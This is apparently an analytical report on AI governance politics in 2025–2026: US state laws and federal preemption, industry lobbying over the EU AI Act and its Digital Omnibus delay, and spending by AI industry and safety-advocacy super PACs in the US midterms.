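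The push for federal preemption has had no obvious effect on the number of new state AI laws. In 2025, when Congress twice considered preemption, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus. That is close to the 107 laws adopted in 2024, although the two counts may define an AI law differently.

The main frontier safety bills also kept advancing. Newsom signed SB 53 in California three months after the moratorium failed, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after Trump had issued his order. Illinois then passed its own law in 2026, with the independent audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Illinois passed a stronger law after the order than California had passed before it, which suggests that the order did not frighten the states.

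Colorado is the best evidence for a chilling effect, since it weakened its law while the Justice Department was suing over it. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original act long before. He called a special session to amend it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order, and legislators delayed the act when they could not agree on changes. The lawsuits may have helped him get a lighter law, but he already wanted one.

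The content of other state laws could also suggest a chill, though the trend toward more modest laws began before the moratorium. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed to gain support, while more modest ones close to what companies already did became law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed almost eight months before the House passed the moratorium.

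The threat may even have encouraged some states to act quickly. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a state that already has a law can bargain from a stronger position when Congress writes a federal one. California seems to have benefited, since Obernolte and Trahan copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word into their June draft.

Nobody can rule out a chilling effect, because bills that legislators never wrote leave no record. But in the one well-documented case, the pressure came from opponents within the state. California legislators cut SB 53's audits and fines to satisfy them, about two months after the U.S. Senate had voted down the moratorium.

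## Why did the EU delay parts of its AI Act?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and scheduled most of the rules to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. Companies had campaigned for a delay, and critics of the industry call the result a victory for lobbyists. But the EU did not postpone its rules for the most capable models, although leading AI developers had been fighting those rules since 2023.

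### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act regulates how people use AI. It bans some uses, such as harmful manipulation, and allows high-risk uses if companies meet requirements on matters such as risk management and accuracy. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes two high-risk groups. The first is stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education, policing and migration. The second is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

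Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

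These rules matter most for restraint. They apply directly to frontier developers, and the Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model, which puts the Act on the third rung of the ladder of restraint.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to a consultation that the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. Businesses, campaign groups, unions and research institutes all supported some mandatory rules, but businesses wanted laxer ones. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

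The Commission's 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of foundation models, the broad models that other companies build applications on. Developers would have had to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and limit their environmental impact, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

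The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet senior politicians. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. This shows who had access, but not whether the meetings changed officials' views.

The same group thinks two European start-ups had more effect than the American companies. One was France's Mistral, which had 22 employees and was just over two months old when it met the head of the Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister who had said in 2022, while in office, that "we need more regulation". He helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

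The other start-up was Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, a German campaign group, show that the company wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI but not the models, and the German government adopted this position.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. In December, after 36 hours of talks, Parliament and the member states dropped most of the duties Parliament had wanted. Every provider would have to meet transparency rules, and only those with models above the computing threshold would have further duties. Corporate Europe Observatory believed GPT-4 was then the only such model. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

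Corporate Europe Observatory calls this capture. The two start-ups had exceptional access, and their governments argued for what the start-ups wanted. But France and Germany also had their own reasons to want successful AI companies, so they may have needed little persuading. The two governments also did not get everything they wanted, since the duties for the most advanced models became binding law instead of self-regulation.

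Their hope of building an independent European industry soon looked less realistic. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Mistral negotiated the deal while lobbying to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front.

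### Who shaped the code of practice?

The Act left many details to a code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a simpler way to show they comply with the Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

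Some participants had better access than others. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on interviews and leaked papers, found that model developers attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Campaigners, writers and smaller companies mostly had to submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they liked. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels.

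The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process, because some of the consultants worked with Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The groups complained about this to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The interviewees said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but no control over the text.

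Lobbying papers reveal more than meetings do. Unlike American disclosures, Germany's official register, the Lobbyregister, often includes the papers, with their dates and recipients. Its entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists six papers from Google's German subsidiary about the code. Google sent them, including one of 102 pages, to three ministries and members of the German parliament between October 2024 and February 2025.

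Google sent a much shorter one, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. It criticised the code's second draft, which required developers to check whether data sets they obtained from others complied with copyright law. Google wanted the code to require only "reasonable efforts". The third draft required developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such data sets.

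Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft also matched a request from Google and Microsoft. The two companies had asked, in identical words, for developers to be able to choose whether to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The draft moved this risk to the optional list, though developers would still have to consider it under some conditions.

This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but it isn't conclusive, since "reasonable efforts" is a common legal phrase and other participants may have asked for the same changes. The drafters also had their own reason to compromise, because a voluntary code is useless if developers refuse to sign it. Meta had threatened not to sign, and Google had expressed doubts.

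The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, two months late. Google had opposed mandatory external risk assessments, but the code still expects independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. The code also kept five copyright measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Meta refused to sign. Google signed but complained about the copyright rules and steps that might slow approvals, as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports.

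Developers therefore seem to have gained more on copyright and discrimination than on catastrophic risk, perhaps because they fought harder over copyright. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

### From "stop the clock" to the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The signatories included Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral. They wanted to delay both the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start that August, and the high-risk duties.

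The Commission replied that it would not delay the Act, at least for now, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the original Act had specified.

By November the Commission had changed its mind about the high-risk duties. On 19 November it published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), alongside separate proposals to loosen data protection law. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once standards and other support were ready. If these were late, the duties would start anyway in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products.

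Trade groups had asked for something similar. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the companies' submissions. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the EU published the standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted a similar delay for the Act more generally. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act while it considered reforms.

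Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. Lawmakers had separated it from the data protection proposals and passed it quickly because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have started on 2 August.

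### What did the companies get?

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), differed from both the Commission's proposal and the companies' requests. The table compares four of those requests with the law's text.

| What companies or trade groups wanted | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties at least 12 months after standards are ready | A delay tied to standards, with final deadlines | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
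| No public registration of systems that a company decides are not high-risk after all | End this registration | Registration stays, but companies give less information |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in any AI system or model | Allow it where necessary | Allowed only where "strictly necessary", with safeguards |
| A pause of the whole Act | No general pause | No general pause |

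The fixed dates were a compromise. Under DigitalEurope's proposal, standards published in June 2028 would have postponed the duties until at least June 2029. Under the final law, the duties for stand-alone systems start in December 2027 even if the standards are late. Companies therefore gain nothing from slow work on standards, unless they persuade the EU to change the law again.

The industry lost more clearly on registration. A company can decide that its system is not high-risk even if the system belongs to a category that normally is. DigitalEurope and another trade group, Dot Europe, wanted such companies to be exempt from registration, and the Commission agreed. But the final law kept the requirement because lawmakers considered it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

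The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent ("nudification"). The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they can foreseeably produce this material and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

Critics who judge the Omnibus only by the Commission's proposal miss these changes. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) points out that seven of the eight major changes examined by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl closely matched the industry's positions. But most of the eight concerned data protection, which the Omnibus on AI left for later negotiations. The two groups were also looking for Big Tech's influence, and a match can't show whether the Commission would have made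 the same proposal anyway. In one case, the groups themselves thought insurance companies had more influence than technology companies.

### What happened to the rules for frontier models?

The Omnibus did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.5 billion, whereas the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

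In some ways, the Omnibus strengthened supervision of the largest companies. The AI Office now oversees most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When it investigates these systems, it can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties. Large companies may still prefer this to dealing with separate regulators in 27 countries.

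However, the European Commission can no longer formally approve the code of practice through a legal act, though it still assesses whether the code is adequate. This probably matters little for developers that have signed the code, and the Commission says most of the relevant ones have.

A bigger danger is that the AI Office will lack the staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to later budgets. Companies could therefore face little enforcement even if they lose the argument over the rules.

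### Why did the EU delay only the high-risk duties?

The official explanation, given in the European Union regulation, is that Europe wasn't ready. Technical standards, which turn broad legal requirements into specific tests and procedures, were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the high-risk duties. Without standards, a company that makes hiring software would have to work out for itself how accurate the software must be, and might guess wrong.

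This explanation fits what the EU delayed. The high-risk duties depended on unfinished standards, while the rules for frontier models already had a code of practice. If lobbying by frontier developers had been the main cause, their duties should have been among the first delayed. The delay mostly helps other companies, such as those selling AI for hiring, education or medical devices, though large technology companies sell some of these systems too.

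But the EU did not have to wait so long for late standards, because the Act allowed the Commission to write its own technical specifications if standards were late or inadequate. Late standards also don't explain why the Commission tried to end registration for systems that companies had judged exempt. Lobbying and the Commission's wish to reduce regulation better explain changes like that.

That wish had support from outside the technology industry. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that excessive regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the Act until the EU better understood its drawbacks. The Commission now had an argument from a respected European for doing what many companies wanted. It had already dropped a proposed law on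 liability for harm caused by AI.

Some governments wanted a delay as well. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, before the companies published their letter. National interests probably also influenced how the final law treats machinery. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk rules and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machine safety. This helps European manufacturers, including many in Germany and Italy, far more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

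The United States also applied pressure. In February 2025, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code of practice and pressed for a pause in the Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to compromise. But the United States had focused on the code, and the Commission still published it and began enforcing the underlying rules on schedule.

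The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The EU clearly moved away from the original Act in the direction companies wanted. But at least some delay was likely without their campaign, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It is also hard to say how much the public lost. Liberties, a civil liberties group, complains that the Commission skipped the impact assessment that might have shown the extent of the loss.

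Lobbying probably had more effect on the details than on the decision to delay. It may have more effect next time, because companies now know that the EU will postpone a deadline shortly before it arrives. If standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies can again cite them as a reason for delay. The Commission can weaken that argument by finishing its guidance early and writing its own specifications where standards are missing.

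## What did industry super PACs achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections. The spenders included Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, and its rival Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway, and it lost the close race it spent the most on. Its main target, the New York legislator Alex Bores, lost, but to a co-sponsor of his AI safety law.

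### The model the AI industry copied

Leading the Future took its methods from Fairshake, a network of super PACs that serves the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on 67 House and Senate seats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). They spent about $40 million of that on the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had criticized the industry, lost his seat. But they also spent about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats.

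Fairshake raises a very large fund, rewards allies in both parties and punishes a few opponents. Most of the rewards are small sums for candidates who would win anyway, which earns goodwill and raises the network's win rate. Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate in 2024, as White notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), and said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

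Industry super PACs usually advertise on issues other than their industry, because they want to change who wins and voters may care little about the industry or dislike it. In Texas, Leading the Future promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination.

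Fairshake punishes a few opponents in order to frighten many more. For a legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict bill, the threat costs roughly

chance of being attacked × fall in the chance of re-election if attacked.

Suppose that 100 legislators each see a 10% chance of being attacked if they sponsor a bill, and that an attack would lower their chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers each legislator's chance of re-election by an average of two points, which may deter many of them even though the super PAC can afford to attack only ten. If the threat works perfectly, the super PAC attacks nobody and spends nothing on attacks, so neither its victories nor its spending can measure its influence.

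People who follow the AI super PACs think deterrence is a large part of their purpose. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said one of their main aims was "sending a message to other candidates". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune he understood Leading the Future's message to be that politicians who lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets.

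### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and announced that it had more than $100 million. Some of that money had probably only been pledged, since the network had raised $50.8 million by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

Leading the Future's largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against SB 1047. They eventually gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz also funds Fairshake, whose spokesman, Josh Vlasto, leads Leading the Future, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed.

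The network wants a single national AI standard that overrides state laws. Both it and Public First support some guardrails, such as protections for children, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Leading the Future works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, and gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. Separate arms let it present one candidate as a loyal Trump supporter and another as a good Democrat without putting both messages under one name. Its finances are hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules.

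Meta set up its own committees for state elections. Forge the Future supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats in Illinois. By 6 March 2026 the two had spent $1.6 million, compared with Leading the Future's $11.3 million, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. Meta had put far more into another committee, American Tech Excellence, which had $45 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists that committee as dormant. An idle fund of that size could be a threat to state legislators, or Meta may have been saving it for later.

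### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He had worked for the data company Palantir and left over its contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026). As a state assembly member, he co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the winner.

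Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Smaller groups brought the total on his side to about $19 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). One of them was the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from technology workers. Other outside groups also spent on the race, which became the most expensive House primary of the year at over $40 million. Together, the two AI networks spent about two-fifths of their primary money on it, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

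The attacks on Bores had nearly stopped by the end of the campaign. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists only one expenditure against him from 15 June until the vote on 23 June, $70,738 that Think Big spent on mail. Over the same period, Public First's Democratic arm bought television and digital advertising in blocks of $100,000 or more.

Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

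If Leading the Future wanted fewer supporters of AI regulation in Congress, Bores's defeat did not help. The group may not even have caused it, since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would go on supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

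Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had worked on SB 1047, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made Bores nationally known, but he also had $19 million of advertising supporting him, so nobody can say how much of his rise was a backlash against the attacks.

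The result may still have helped Leading the Future by making politicians less willing to write AI regulation. The legislator who led the work on the RAISE Act lost, while one who only co-sponsored it won, so an ambitious politician might conclude that voting for such bills is safer than writing them. But one race, won by the favourite, is weak evidence for this effect.

### Safe seats and a loss in South Carolina

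Leading the Future spent much more cautiously after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network held $34 million. It ultimately spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated that 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races.

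South Carolina was the main exception. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July and said in a debate the next month that "we need to build data centers". American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff.

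Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. An outside group's advertisement said that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that normally votes Republican.

| Race | Whom the industry's side supported | Amount | Result |
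|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in her primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of AI money than they seem, because the candidates' parties predict the outcomes better than their views on AI do. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and Republicans in close races were at risk of losing whoever paid for their advertisements. In Florida, Public First spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's Republican opponent, who also lost.

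The national swing also hurt Fairshake, but its losses still undermine its strategy. When Brown ran for the Senate again in Ohio, crypto super PACs spent $64 million to stop him, but he won. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from legislators' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists who want to make peace with the Democrats are meeting "a wall of resentment". An industry that tries and fails to defeat a candidate can therefore end up worse off than if it had stayed out of the race, because the winner now resents it.

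### How much did each side spend?

Published totals vary widely, because some count donations and others count spending.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Money that AI companies, executives and investors put into elections, according to Campaign Legal Center |
| More than $140 million | What Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 |
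| $107 million | What AI super PACs on both sides had raised by mid-August, according to White's tracker |
| $79 million | What AI super PACs on both sides had spent on 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, according to the same tracker |

The $140 million figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the $107 million figure from Jenkins' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Leading the Future's own April figure is larger than the tracker's August figure for both sides combined, so it presumably includes pledges or groups outside the tracker, such as Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI. A Bloomberg headline put AI election money at about $110 million. That is too large to match the spending White counted, so it probably covers something broader, such as money raised or spending that includes state races.

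The $79 million includes both networks, so it doesn't measure industry opposition to regulation. By June, groups favouring regulation had spent more on races than the industry's side, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to figures from Transformer that Rogelberg cites.

Rouhandeh's count for late October seems to reverse this, with $29 million from pro-AI groups and $21 million from sceptics. But it lists only two candidates with more than $1 million of support from sceptics, and Bores is not one of them, although he had about $15 million from Public First alone. Adding that money would bring the sceptics' total to about $36 million. Even if the count also left out the $8 million spent against Bores, the two sides would be nearly level, since the pro-AI total would rise to about $37 million.

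The industry's side could have spent far more. At the end of June, Leading the Future itself still had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2 million between them. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and politicians thinking about the next election have to consider what a super PAC has left as well as what it has spent.

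### Did the money frighten legislators or help them?

The best evidence of deterrence would be a legislator who dropped or softened a bill because of a super PAC, but such a legislator would have every reason to keep quiet. Bills that were weakened after Leading the Future's launch also have other explanations. For example, New York's legislators agreed to weaken the RAISE Act four months after the launch, but they did so in a deal with a governor whom Alphabet and Meta had been lobbying directly.

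Other legislators evidently weren't deterred. Illinois passed a frontier safety law with independent audits in 2026, while Meta had a committee working in the state's elections. In Congress, the main proposals for federal AI rules became stricter during the year Leading the Future had the most money to spend. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop an AI transparency bill and won his campaign for the state Senate, in which he attacked AI super PAC money. The pressure on his bill had come from the White House, though, so his case is better evidence that politicians can safely criticise the industry than that its super PACs failed to scare him.

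The evidence of backlash is easier to find. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements that attacked technology companies or promised to hold them to account. It estimated that these advertisements cost $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, it found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech. One of the newer advertisements attacked Buckhout in North Carolina for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, and many of the advertisements were about electricity prices or tax breaks. Still, candidates in close races usually test a message before spending money on it.

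Leading the Future's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Observers told Sledge that it avoided close races because it had realised how unpopular AI had become. It may also have been saving money, or seen little point in spending against a Democratic wave. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that he had reason to worry about the industry's reputation.

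The super PACs probably threaten members of Congress less than they seemed to in 2025. Being attacked brought Bores national attention and money from a rival network, and in South Carolina opponents used the industry's support against the candidate who received it. However, Public First cannot spend $15 million on every legislator who sponsors a bill, so the next sponsor may face attacks with much less help.

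State legislators are probably easier to frighten than members of Congress. Their campaigns are cheaper, so the same sum buys a larger share of the advertising. Fewer reporters cover them, so an attack is less likely to become a national story. States have also passed the country's only binding safety laws for frontier developers. White's $79 million figure covers only races for Congress.

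## Can AI safety advocates match the industry's political strength?

AI safety advocates spent about as much as the industry on the 2026 congressional elections, but by the middle of the year they had far less money in reserve. They also have allies with large numbers of members who vote, which most AI companies lack. However, most of these allies care more about children, jobs or electricity bills than about slowing frontier AI.

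### Public First's structure and election record

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Carson is also president of ARI, the group that ran advertisements against the first Obernolte–Trahan draft. Public First Action is a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First supports both. The nonprofit campaigns for safety standards, transparency, accountability and whistleblower protection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*.

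Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the $80 million arrived in the last ten days of June, around the New York primary. The organisers credited a backlash against industry attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Carson promised that no official who backed AI safeguards would "stand alone".

Public First's results were mixed. Its largest effort, about $15 million to support Alex Bores, failed. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary, but he lost the general election in a redrawn district that favoured his party, according to White. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat. In Nebraska it spent $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts in his primary, and he was re-elected.

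Neither success shows that the money mattered. Evans was a Republican in a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats, and the crypto industry spent $13.5 million against Ricketts' opponent. As with Fairshake, an overall win rate would be no more informative unless it separated close races from safe ones. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races it spent on, but the same caution applies.

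### Does one frontier developer fund the opposition to the others?

Critics object that much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic and people linked to it, so one frontier developer is paying to oppose its competitors. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic when it adds up the industry's political money, and lists it with OpenAI among donors who want candidates "who will advance their preferred policies".

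Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The first gift was at most a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June, and the two gifts together make up at most two-fifths of its total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, according to Sledge.

The terms that Anthropic (2026) published with the second gift prohibit the group from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Few people knew that this limit applied to the first gift. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the limit only when Transformer asked about the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic may therefore have set the limit as much out of legal caution as on principle.

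Until then, news outlets had assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertising, which made Public First look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future. Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending so far, and Transformer suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger". The super PACs later spent over four times as much on Bores alone, so other donors must have given a great deal.

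The limit does not completely separate Anthropic's money from elections. US tax law lets this type of nonprofit take part in elections if that is not its main activity, which people usually interpret as less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends $60 million from other donors, it can put just under $30 million of that into elections. If it also spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, its total spending rises to $100 million, and it can put just under $50 million into elections. Anthropic's gifts would therefore let it spend nearly $20 million more of other donors' money on elections. Donors can also avoid the tax-law limit by giving directly to the super PACs.

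A stronger reply to the critics is that Anthropic is asking for rules that would bind it too. In its July statement, the company wrote that transparency was no longer enough, and that governments should be able to slow or block deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Public First's independence will face a harder test if Congress considers a rule that Anthropic opposes, because the group will have to choose between the rule and a donor that has given it $40 million.

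### Who else has leverage?

The Guardrails Alliance relies on technology workers. By October 2026 it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported. It also opposes some Democrats, and others in the party warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

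By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent a total of $48 million on races in both parties. Some donors were researchers at AI companies. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he did not want politicians to be afraid to speak. Other donors gave similar reasons. As Olson's theory predicts, most people left such spending to others. A few wealthy donors cared enough to pay anyway, but the movement depends on them.

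Employees of AI companies can also pressure their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company. The $25 million was more than twice what the Guardrails Alliance had raised. AI companies depend on researchers who could easily work elsewhere, much as governments depend on companies that could invest elsewhere. This leverage will shrink if AI takes over the researchers' work.

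ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, mainly seeks access to legislators so that its staff can brief them on the risk of extinction and then ask for their public support. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and warning that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. But the statement did not include the 20-year prohibition in *A Narrow Path*, and the British government had not yet introduced the AI legislation it promised in 2024. A legislator gives up little by signing such a statement, although doing so makes it harder to dismiss the risk later.

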